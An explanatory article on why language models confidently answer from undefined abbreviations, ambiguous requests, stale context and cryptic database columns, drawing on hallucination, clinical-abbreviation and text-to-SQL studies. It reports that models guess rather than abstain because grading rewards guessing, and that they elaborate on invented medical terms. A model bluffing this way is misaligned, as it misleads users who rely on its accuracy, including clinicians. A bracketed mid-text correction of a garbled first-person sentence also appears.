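# How outdated or ambiguous input leads language models to confident errors

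## How a language model fills gaps in its input

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do tools that summarise medical notes, query databases or answer questions about a company's documents. The input often has defects, such as an unexplained abbreviation or a rule that has since been replaced. A careful human assistant would stop and ask about these, but a model usually answers anyway, and its wording seldom shows that anything was missing.

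Researchers call a plausible false statement from a model a hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, with no other information. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. ChatGPT's reply said that the letters can stand for different things, but presented its invented answer as one of the most common meanings. None of the replies included a question about where the letters came from.

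### Prediction, context and retrieval

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A language model's generation loop doesn't stop when a fact is missing. Like any other reply, "I don't know" is produced only if it is a likely enough continuation.

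Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. In post-training, they turn the predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding replies that people or automatic graders prefer.

A trained model can draw on two sources. Its stored knowledge comes from training and is limited to what the training text covered. Its context is everything it receives when answering, including instructions, the question, documents, saved notes and the output of other programs.

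In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program looks through a collection (the web, a hospital's guidelines, a firm's manuals) and adds the passages that best match the user's question to the model's context. The model then continues from this longer text. RAG can supply a definition or a recent fact that was missing from training, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that the 2026 paper is based on, cites several studies in which it reduced hallucination. It also creates a new risk, because a passage that matches the question very well can still be years out of date.

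### Three defects of input

A box in a shared freezer is labeled "K2-T". Somebody knows what the label means, but nothing on the box defines it. The solution is to supply the definition, which usually exists in a colleague's memory or in a file that nobody attached.

Context is ambiguous when a request has several readings. If a friend writes "Let's meet next Friday" on a Wednesday, they could mean the Friday two days away or the one nine days away. Only the friend can say which, so the useful reply is a clarifying question, which language models rarely ask.

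Stale context is text in a model's input that was once correct but is now out of date, like last winter's bus timetable still pinned up in the hall. The timetable is complete and legible, so a reader can't tell that it has expired unless it bears a date and the reader also knows today's. This makes stale context harder to notice than an undefined label or an ambiguous date, which an attentive reader can spot in the text itself.

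The defects overlap in practice. An unexplained abbreviation in a medical note lacks a definition, but a doctor could probably list the likely meanings, and the problem is then to choose between them.

### The abbreviation "MS", with invented numbers

In a medical note, "MS" may mean multiple sclerosis (a disease of the nervous system), mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate (a painkiller). Suppose a note contains "MS", and the only clue to its meaning is that the patient gets breathless on the stairs. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

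| Meaning of "MS" | Notes out of 1,000 | Of those, notes that mention breathlessness | Share of all breathless notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 600 | 60 (10%) | 30% |
| Mitral stenosis | 300 | 120 (40%) | 60% |
| Morphine sulfate | 100 | 20 (20%) | 10% |

Before the clue, the best guess is multiple sclerosis, at 60%. The clue leaves 200 notes in play, and in 120 of them "MS" means mitral stenosis. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

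P(mitral stenosis | breathless) = (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60

So the clue changes which answer is most likely, but the risk of error stays at 40%. A summary of the note would read "The patient has mitral stenosis and is breathless on exertion." That sentence is false for 80 of the 200 patients, and the wording would be the same if the diagnosis were 99% likely.

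A model doesn't fill in a table like this, but its token probabilities do a similar job, well or badly (the next section gives measured error rates on real abbreviations). It too ends up giving one answer, even when its probabilities are spread over several readings. If the software always takes the likeliest token, a model with these odds names mitral stenosis every time. If it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, about four replies in ten name something else, just as flatly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this pattern of incompatible answers to the same question on separate runs confabulation. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday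 is in the autumn. Someone who asks only once can't see that the answers vary.

### Why training and grading favour a guess

Pretraining is part of the explanation. Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a good text predictor should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. More training text reduces spelling errors because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI compares the task to labelling photographs of pets with the animals' birthdays, where skill with images would not help. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

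The later papers reach this through a more general result. Take a test set, half true statements and half random errors, and use the model as a judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous statements. Then

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which for birthdays is much smaller than |E|, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it judges valid and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. In plain terms, a model that cannot tell true statements of some type from false ones will also generate false ones. A hospital's private abbreviation or one firm's code for a customer type is much like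 a birthday in that no rule predicts it and few texts repeat it.

The theorem covers only pretrained models. Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain (decline to give a single answer), but it mostly has not, and Kalai and colleagues blame grading. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining. For the note above, "mitral stenosis" earns 0.6 points on average and even "morphine sulfate" earns 0.1, while asking the doctor earns zero. Kalai and colleagues examine ten widely used tests in their preprint, and nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

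The remedy they favour is old, and some school examinations have used it: take points away for wrong answers. Under the simplest version a right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The expected score of answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

which exceeds zero only if p is above one half. OpenAI's own figures on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much turns on the choice of rule. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Accuracy puts o4-mini ahead by two points. With the penalty, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. A program that printed "I don't know" every time would score zero and beat both.

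One half is a low threshold, however. The guess of mitral stenosis exceeds it, with an expected score of +0.2, but is still wrong for four patients in ten. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, record that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used the +1/0/−1 score in 2026, and they raise this problem. A wrong figure for the capacity of an elevator does more harm than a wrong expansion of "PGGB", but the score deducts one point for either. If a wrong answer loses L points instead, answering has a positive expected score only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and the guess about the note then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so asking is better.

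Kalai and colleagues therefore want each test question to state its own penalty for a wrong answer, and they tried this on four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). The models abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining rose, but not enough. At the settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. I think a separate run with GPT-5-mini shows most clearly how much instructions matter.

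[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled and in the first person. It should read: "A separate run with GPT-5-mini shows most clearly how far instructions matter."]

When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions and got 20.8% wrong. When the prompt stated that abstaining earned no points, it abstained on 1.5% and got 76.7% wrong. The extra guessing raised its accuracy only from 16.0% to 21.8%.

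Grading matters only if it affects how models are developed, and there is less evidence for that. OpenAI concedes that tests do not directly cause hallucinations, but claims that developers choose methods and models by their test scores. Outsiders cannot check the reward functions used to train the leading reasoning models because, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes, they are undocumented. Smaller open models can be studied more directly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B rarely abstained from answering, even on questions it got wrong. After training with a different reward, it abstained on 55.2% of one set of factual questions and 27.5% of a set of hard science questions. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included underspecified questions, false premises and outdated information. Extra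 training for step-by-step reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, which is consistent with the incentive account but does not prove it.

Penalties in training also have drawbacks. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in which a small model gets most questions wrong early in training, so a fixed reward pushes it towards declining to answer. The model then settles into declining before it has found the answers it could have learned. *TIAR* (2026) criticises the fixed threshold of one half for treating all questions as equally hard. However, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

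### An objection from the architecture

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the view that language models guess because they are rewarded for guessing. They argue that this view makes no sense because a transformer, the network design behind these models, must always produce a continuation. They also argue that a token's probability reflects how common a pattern is in text, not whether the model has the fact. A learned "I don't know" would then be one more pattern, and the model would have no way to determine when to use it. They propose an external checker, the Licensing Oracle, which compares claims with a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail the check. They report that it prevented all false answers in their own experiments.

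The point about continuations is true but explains little, because "I don't know" is also a continuation, and a change of prompt cut GPT-5-mini's use of it from 63.2% to 1.5%. The claim about probabilities seems too strong. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds internal signs in reasoning models of whether a problem is solvable, even when the reply doesn't indicate that it is unsolvable.

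The objection is stronger when the information is out of date. Suppose the old timetable gives a bus at 8:15 and the model puts 98% on that answer. The penalty for an error would have to exceed 49 points before abstaining scored better than answering. Better scoring relies on doubt already present in the model's probabilities, and here there is hardly any, so something outside the model has to supply the date. An external checker's facts would also need to be kept up to date, because an outdated source would approve the 8:15 too.

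Ambiguous requests are also hard to fit into the theory because Kalai and colleagues define an error by the prompt and reply alone. In their example, a user who asks about phones and means land lines receives an answer about cellphones, which their definition does not count as an error. Their criticism of grading still applies, because a test that gives no credit for clarifying questions discourages models from asking them.

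### What "confident" can mean

In everyday use, a confident answer is one without a hedge, which anyone can check by reading the reply. For example, "The patient has mitral stenosis" is confident, while "MS probably means mitral stenosis here" is hedged.

Researchers sometimes ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. That percentage is itself generated text, and it may bear little relation to how often the model is right. Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and actual success. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, Kalai and colleagues found that most models had calibration errors above 70%. A low calibration error doesn't guarantee good answers, because a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

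Token probabilities come directly from the model's computation, but researchers need access to them, and chatbot users rarely have it. The probabilities also depend on wording. "Mitral stenosis" and "a narrowed mitral valve" express the same interpretation and split its probability, so the figure for either phrase understates the model's total for that interpretation. Post-training can make these probabilities match the rate of correct answers less closely, even if they matched well after pretraining.

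Most of the studies described below record only the wording of the model's answers. They count a wrong answer as a confident error if it came without a hedge, a question or a refusal, so their counts don't distinguish an answer to which the model assigned a 60% probability from one to which it assigned 99%. A filter that withheld low-probability answers could catch the error at 60% but would miss the one at 99%.

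## Clinical abbreviations and invented medical terms

Abbreviations make up 30–50% of the words in clinical text, compared with less than 1% in news articles, according to *A deep database of medical abbreviations and acronyms for natural language processing* (Grossman Liu et al., 2021). The researchers merged eight existing lists into one database, the Medical Abbreviation and Acronym Meta-Inventory, which contains 104,057 abbreviations and 170,426 meanings. About 23% of the abbreviations have more than one meaning, and 7% have at least four. "PA" has the most, with 142, including physician assistant, psoriatic arthritis and Pennsylvania.

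Even an abbreviation with a single listed meaning can be misread, because usage differs between hospitals and specialties, and a list compiled elsewhere may lack the local meaning. Clinicians also misread abbreviations. *PLACID* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) retells a case in which a clinician took "CA", written for "cancer", to mean "cardiac arrest". Staff began resuscitation, exposed the patient to harmful stimulant drugs and delayed the chemotherapy. In a test by Google researchers, described in *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* (Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues, 2022), board-certified physicians expanded 88.7% of the abbreviations correctly.

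### What a model learns from public text

Hospitals keep patient notes confidential, so general-purpose models learn clinical shorthand mostly from the public web. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) measured how much of this shorthand the web contains. They worked mainly with older models whose training text can be inspected, such as Meta's LLaMA (2023).

For each pair of abbreviation and meaning, they first counted the documents that contain both. A raw count overstates the link, since a page about a cancer clinic in Los Angeles may use "CA" for California. They therefore sampled up to 500 of these documents and had the model GPT-4o judge whether the abbreviation had the intended meaning in each. The estimate is

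documents linking the pair = documents containing both × share of the sample with the intended meaning

Suppose 10,000 documents contained both "CA" and "cancer", and GPT-4o accepted 300 of the 500 it read. The estimate would be 6,000. This method misses documents that use "fx" without ever writing "fracture". For one of their two test sets, Jia and colleagues also made an estimate from all documents containing the abbreviation, and kept the larger figure.

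The other test set was drawn from the Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory (CASI), a collection of excerpts from real notes. It had 5,887 excerpts covering 59 acronyms and 147 meanings, and the models had to write out the meaning without a list to choose from. Accuracy was higher for pairs of acronym and meaning that occur more often in training text. The rank correlation between a pair's estimated count and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model and the text collection (1 would mean the same ordering, 0 no relation). Raw counts gave weaker correlations, from 0.44 to 0.66.

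The correlation fits the earlier argument about birthdays and other rarely repeated facts, but it doesn't prove that the models learned anything from the counted documents. It was no stronger for a model's own training text than for other collections, probably because the collections draw on much the same web pages.

The web is also a poor sample of hospital writing. For their second test set, MedLingo, Jia and colleagues picked 100 abbreviations from one hospital's discharge notes. An abbreviation's frequency in the notes was almost unrelated to its frequency in Dolma, a 4.5-terabyte collection of training text (the correlation was 0.15, which could be chance). "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in the notes, but the estimated number of documents containing it was 12 in Dolma and zero in two other collections. Every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed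 the AVSS question.

Abbreviations also tend to have different meanings on different websites. In Dolma, 56% of the sampled documents that use "BM" for breast milk came from patient forums, while 92% of those that use it for bone marrow came from research publications. Removing forums to raise the quality of the training text would therefore also make the breast milk meaning much rarer.

### The common meaning and the right one

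A program can score well on abbreviations by always giving the most common meaning. Before Jia and colleagues balanced the CASI data, "PT" meant physical therapy in 452 excerpts, prothrombin time (a blood-clotting test) in 22, posterior tibial in 21 and prothrombin in one. A program that always printed "physical therapy" would be right 91% of the time but would misread every mention of the clotting test. Jia and colleagues capped each meaning at 50 excerpts and dropped the rarest ones, which would lower the same program's score to 54%.

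The researchers used the balanced data to find pairs on which the smallest LLaMA did much better or worse than expected from frequency, then tested the larger versions on the same pairs. The table shows some of these pairs, with accuracy as the percentage of excerpts each model got right.

| Abbreviation and meaning | Estimated documents | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC, post anesthesia care | 25 | 60% | 85% | 85% | 89% |
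| PAC, premature atrial contraction | 200 | 72% | 84% | 96% | 98% |
| MP, metatarsophalangeal | 259 | 70% | 64% | 58% | 58% |
| AMA, advanced maternal age | 844 | 0% | 0% | 77% | 94% |
| PD, phosphate dehydrogenase | 1,889 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| DC, discharge | 29,024 | 31% | 38% | 66% | 72% |
| DC, direct current | 120,562 | 26% | 86% | 64% | 92% |
| OP, operative | 167,626 | 28% | 78% | 28% | 40% |

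Only about 25 documents link "PAC" with "post anesthesia care", yet the smallest model interpreted the abbreviation correctly 60% of the time and the largest 89%. Clues in the excerpts may partly explain this. Jia and colleagues note that CASI text sometimes reveals the answer, for example by mentioning "enterocutaneous fistula" before "EC fistula". A phrase such as "moved to the PAC unit" would also make the meaning easy to guess.

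"PD" meaning phosphate dehydrogenase occurs in about 75 times as many documents, but the largest model got only 11% of those excerpts right. In medical text "PD" far more often means something else, such as Parkinson's disease. The number of documents for a meaning may therefore matter less than how it compares with the numbers for the abbreviation's other meanings. The results for "PAC" and "DC" fit this pattern, since the largest model was more accurate on the more common meaning of each. This evidence is thin because it covers only two abbreviations, and the table reports accuracy but not which wrong meanings the models wrote.

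Larger models usually did better on the awkward pairs, most clearly on "AMA", but accuracy fell with size on "MP" and went up and down on "OP". A model that defaults to common meanings would interpret "PT" correctly in most notes, but its errors would affect the patients who had a clotting test.

### Detecting an abbreviation and expanding it

Hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company may run a small model on their own computers. Aithal and colleagues tested four general-purpose models of this kind on sentences from PubMed, an index of medical research. Apple's model found the abbreviation in 98.8% of 2,026 sentences. Mistral 7B detected fewer abbreviations but had the best score for expanding them, 0.655, compared with just under 0.60 for Apple's model.

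The expansion score of 0.655 is a ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of the word sequence in an answer matches the reference, so it doesn't mean that 65.5% of the expansions were right. "Premature ventricular contraction" in place of "premature atrial contraction" would score about 0.67, although it names a different heartbeat problem. A correct answer in different words could score lower than this wrong one.

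In a second arrangement, a general model finds the abbreviation and a model with extra medical training expands it. The score rose to about 0.81. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the second test used a larger set of 6,299 sentences, assumed perfect detection and specified which abbreviation to expand. However, the medical models also beat the general ones in the second test, so medical training probably accounts for some of the gain.

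The test contained little ambiguity. Its 1,103 acronyms had 1,323 meanings in total, so most had only one. The right meaning was the most common one in the corpus in all but 9.7% of the sentences, so a lookup table that always returned the most common meaning would have been right about 90% of the time. The models scored lower, which suggests that they often had not learned the right meaning, a different problem from choosing wrongly between two meanings they had learned.

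Aithal and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence, and found cases where a model gave a wrong expansion with about 98% confidence. They don't report how often this happened. One medical model, MedGemma, expressed more doubt in its written reasoning. For "PT" in a sentence about recognising famous faces and voices, it listed personal trainer, physical therapy and pattern recognition, then noted that none of them fitted. For "SP", it concluded that the meaning was hard to determine. Expressing doubt is the right response to a missing definition, but the system is designed to output a single expansion with a confidence score, so anyone who reads only that output could miss the doubt.

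### Why some tests give much higher scores

Other studies have reported much better results. In their review *Clinical Insights*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2024) cite a study in which GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, reached an accuracy of 0.96 on CASI without extra training. They also cite a German study of ChatGPT and Bing that found an F1 score of only 0.679 (F1 combines the share of answers that are right with the share of targets found, and 1 is perfect). On the balanced version of CASI, Jia and colleagues measured 0.76 for Llama 3.3 70B. This model is newer than GPT-3.5 but scored 20 points lower, which suggests that test setup matters a great deal.

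Balancing is one such difference, as the "PT" example showed, and a list of candidate meanings is another. Many older systems chose each abbreviation's meaning from a closed list. A model given such a list doesn't have to produce the meaning itself, but a doctor who pastes a note into a chatbot supplies no list.

Some models may also have memorised the answers during training. Neveditsin and colleagues warn that this can happen with terms from a published dataset, and CASI dates from 2014. Jia and colleagues left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their CASI test for this reason. They searched for ten CASI sentences in two of the training collections and found none, which gives modest reassurance about the models trained on those collections.

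Memorisation can't explain every high score, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got 96% on MedLingo, which was new and gave very little context. That is the strongest evidence here that a large commercial model knows most hospital shorthand. But a 4% error rate still adds up over a long document. If a note contained 50 abbreviations and the model had an independent 96% chance of expanding each one correctly, it would get the whole note right only about 13% of the time. The model should do better than this on ordinary notes, because MedLingo deliberately includes rare abbreviations.

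Test text can also be cleaner than real notes. *Medical Abbreviation Disambiguation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 substantially outperformed LLaMA on MeDAL, a dataset made from PubMed abstracts by replacing full terms with their abbreviations. Researchers write abstracts in full sentences for readers they don't know, whereas the sample note that Jia and colleagues print has entries such as "HEENT: EOMI, PERRLA", where the context for each abbreviation is more abbreviations. Google's 2022 system scored 92.1–97.1% on four test sets and beat the physicians, but it had a similar advantage on two of the sets, which Rajkomar and colleagues made by taking notes with the terms written out and inserting the abbreviations themselves.

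### Whole patient records

Unlike a single excerpt, a complete patient record may contain several documents that disagree about the same fact. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance on clinical registry*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested two language models on the unprocessed records of 25 heart patients. Hospitals send data on such patients to a national registry, and trained staff called abstractors answer the registry's questions from the records. Two certified abstractors answered each of 232 questions. They agreed about 98% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the harder questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones. For each question, the model had access only to the relevant types of document.

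Overall, 87% of the models' answers matched the abstractors' exactly. Before looking at any output, the abstractors had sorted the questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning they involved. Accuracy was 96% on the simplest category, which asked about medications and events, and 62% on questions about when something happened. The models got the arrival time right for only 20% of patients. A triage note, an ambulance handover and a billing record may each give a different time, so the models have to decide which document to trust.

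The prompt told the models to decline when they weren't confident. They declined 1% of the time overall and 4.9% on the timing questions, where more than a third of their answers were wrong. Matheson and colleagues, like Kalai and colleagues, blame training that rewards guessing.

The timing category contains only four questions, so the 62% is a rough figure. Two of the four lead researchers work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it. The study doesn't separate errors over abbreviations from other errors. It does show that most of the hard questions had answers people could find in the record, but the 98% agreement is an average over many easy questions, and the abstractors may have disagreed more often on the hard ones.

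### Expanding abbreviations first

One possible fix is to spell out every abbreviation before another program uses the note. In *ACE-ICD*, Le, Haddadan and Thieu (2025) had Llama 3 models rewrite hospital discharge summaries this way, then used both the original and rewritten notes to train a program that assigns billing and diagnosis codes.

The size of the rewriting model made a large difference. On Google's test set of altered discharge notes, a model with 1 billion parameters expanded 18.8% of the abbreviations correctly, and one with 70 billion expanded 60.8%. Only exact matches with the reference counted as correct, and a looser rule added at most four points. Detection was much better than expansion, as in *PLACID*, and even the smallest model found 84.5% of the abbreviations.

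Bad expansions made the coding program worse than it was with no expansions. Expansions from the mid-sized models helped a little, and those from the largest helped most. With the 70-billion-parameter model and a further training technique, the F1 score on the 50 most common codes rose modestly, from 73.5 to 75.0. Many abbreviations were still expanded wrongly, but these errors did little damage, probably in part because the program also trained on the original notes. Le and colleagues also suggest that a wrong expansion may be harmless if it is unrelated to any code.

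A person reading an expanded note has less protection. The largest model expanded "opa" (an oropharyngeal airway, a device that keeps a patient's throat open) to "office of personnel administration", an error a nurse would spot. But it also expanded "vma" (vanillylmandelic acid) to "visual motor assessment", which sounds like a real examination. The prompt had told the model not to mention the abbreviations again, so the reader would not see the original term. Keeping each abbreviation in brackets after its expansion would at least let a reader check.

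A glossary of the hospital's own abbreviations would supply the missing definitions, and some indirect evidence suggests it would help. Google's system, trained on text made with a hand-checked dictionary of abbreviations, scored at least 92.1% on all four of its test sets. On one of those sets, the largest Llama model, with no dictionary, reached 60.8% under stricter scoring. Jia and colleagues found that LLaMA 2 13B rose from 0.61 to 0.84 on MedLingo after extra training that included notes from the collection behind the test. OpenBioLLM 70B, which had other biomedical training, scored 0.80, slightly below the 0.83 of the model it was built on. Training that included the hospital's own notes seems to have helped more than other biomedical training.

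None of these studies tested the simplest version, putting a hospital's glossary into the model's context along with the note. Grossman Liu and colleagues considered it unfeasible for every American hospital to compile its own inventory without full automation, which did not exist in 2021. A glossary also doesn't show which listed meaning applies in a particular note, though it could help if it recorded how often each meaning occurs locally, as two lists from Vanderbilt University Medical Center do.

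### Terms that mean nothing

Omar, Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to invented medical terms in *Multi-model assurance analysis*. They wrote 300 brief patient cases, which physicians checked, and put one invented laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or disease into each. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". Each case had a short and a long version with the same medical content. A model failed if it accepted the invented detail and elaborated on it.

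On average, the six models failed 66% of the time. GPT-4o did best, failing 53% of the time. Errors were slightly more common in short cases than in long ones. Omar and colleagues also changed the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and found no significant improvement. This suggests that the models often elaborated because that was the most likely continuation, not just by chance.

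The researchers then added a one-line caution that the information supplied might be wrong. The average failure rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell from 53% to 23%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a statement from the researchers' institution, presents the caution as a practical safeguard. It is easy to add, but the best model still failed in nearly one case in four. The experiment couldn't show whether the caution causes false alarms, because every case contained an invented term. A model that doubted every unfamiliar term would have scored perfectly, even though it would also have rejected "AVSS".

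In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia and colleagues asked four general models about 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. When the question was whether any evidence supported the claim, 85% of the answers rejected it and 10% supported it. When the question was worded as if the claim were true ("How do vaccines contain microchips?"), 54% rejected it and 31% supported it. The invented terms work similarly, since a case that reports a patient's serum neurostatin level implies that such a test exists.

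*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review of robustness tests, classes the experiment as one that doesn't mimic real-world use, because the researchers misled the models on purpose. The 66% failure rate comes from cases built as traps, which would be far less common among ordinary medical questions. But a typing error or a bad voice transcription can also produce a meaningless term by accident. An abbreviation that only one hospital uses may also look much like an invented word to a model, because the training text explains neither.

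Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. They graded the errors by severity, since a clinician who acts on a made-up treatment protocol does more harm than one who looks for a made-up citation. A 2026 follow-up by the Mount Sinai group addressed the complaint about realism more directly. The researchers inserted one false statement into each of a set of real discharge summaries and also used health myths from social media, according to HCPLive's *Mapping medical misinformation risks in the age of generative AI*. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, says current models can accept a false claim by default if it is written in confident medical language.

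Looking up an unfamiliar term would catch "serum neurostatin" if the source is sound. In 2024, scientists posted findings online about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented and blamed on computer use. The authors' names were also fake, and one of the funders was the "University of Fellowship of the Ring", according to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that chatbots went on to describe the disease as real. Looking up bixonimania would have turned up a definition on the web but not in a hospital's own glossary.

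## Undocumented codes and column names in databases

Companies keep much of their information in relational databases, as tables of rows and columns. The column names are often cryptic. Nagarajan and Altman (2026), in *DBAutoDoc*, give "cust_cd", "trn_amt_3" and "flg_b" as examples, and note that the developers who knew what such names meant have often left. They call a database with no documentation at all a "dark database". No large study has counted these databases, but Nagarajan and Altman say they are common among their own clients.

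To get a figure out of a database, someone normally writes a query in SQL, a programming language that most office workers don't know. A text-to-SQL system accepts a question in plain words and has a language model write the query. The model's context contains the question and the schema (the list of tables and columns), sometimes with a few sample rows. The database program then runs the query and returns the result. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, define the task as finding the most probable query Q for a question q and a schema S:

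best query = the Q that maximises P(Q | q, S)

One example is the question "How many orders were placed in 2023?", asked about a table with a column named "year". The model has to turn "how many" into a count and "in 2023" into the condition year = 2023, which is easy because the column's name makes its meaning clear. If the column were named "f3", the model would still write the most probable query, even though the name doesn't indicate what the column contains.

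### One column, two totals

Suppose a company has a table named "customers" with 10,300 rows. Its "st" column holds 1, 2 or 9, and a manager asks, "How many active customers do we have?" The name "st" probably stands for "status", but the schema doesn't define the three numbers. Two possible readings follow, with invented totals.

| Reading of "st" | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 = active, 2 = inactive, 9 = unknown | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE st = 1` | 4,120 |
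| 1 = applied, 2 = active, 9 = closed | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE st = 2` | 5,310 |

A data dictionary is a document that defines each column, code and value in a database. The entry "customers.st: 1 = applied, 2 = active, 9 = closed" would show that the second query is correct. Without that entry, a model could easily choose the first query, because programmers often use 1 for "yes" or "on", and the manager would get a figure 22% too low.

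The database program wouldn't catch the mistake. It checks that a query is grammatical and that its tables and columns exist. If the model invented a column named "status", the query would fail with an error message, and the model could try again. But both queries in the table run without errors, and "You have 4,120 active customers" is a believable answer. Sample rows would show the model the values 1, 2 and 9, but not which of them means "active". To find out, a careful analyst might check which customers had ordered recently, or ask a colleague.

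*The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) describes an error on a table of molecules, where a column named "label" marks carcinogenic compounds with a plus sign. A text-to-SQL system used the minus sign and answered incorrectly. With the column renamed "carcinogenic_flag", the system used the plus sign and answered correctly.

### Abbreviated column names

In *NameGuess*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) abbreviated more of the column names in Spider, a set of 10,181 questions about 200 databases in which only 6.6% of the column names are abbreviations. The share of generated queries that exactly matched the reference query fell from 66.63% to 56.09%. In one example, the request is for the names of all customers sorted by account balance, and the table has columns "c_name" and "acc_bal", but the generated query selects the customer ID and sorts by account type.

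That result is now mainly of historical interest because it came from T5-large, a tiny model by current standards. Later papers still repeat it, sometimes with the wrong source. *Automatic Prompt Engineering with No Task Cues and No Tuning* (Chowdhury, Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues, 2026) credits it to a 2022 paper that supplied only the 66.63% baseline.

A more serious objection, raised in *Columbo* (2025), is that a program made the abbreviations in *NameGuess*, partly by dropping letters at random. Some look unlike anything a developer would write, such as "r" for "area" and "mmj" for "medical". The ten-point drop may therefore overstate the effect of real abbreviations. However, *Columbo* also cites a 2025 study by Luoma and Kumar, which found that abbreviated names significantly reduce text-to-SQL accuracy.

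Zhang and colleagues also tested how well models and people expand abbreviated names. GPT-4 gave the exact reference name for 54.7% of the hardest group of names and 72–80% of the other groups. People managed 30.2% on the hardest group and at most 53.7% on any other. The real success rate is probably lower for both, because the people who prepared the test discarded any name they still found unclear after reading the table's description and sample values. The missing information often isn't in the name, so if people do worse than GPT-4, better guessing is unlikely to solve the whole problem.

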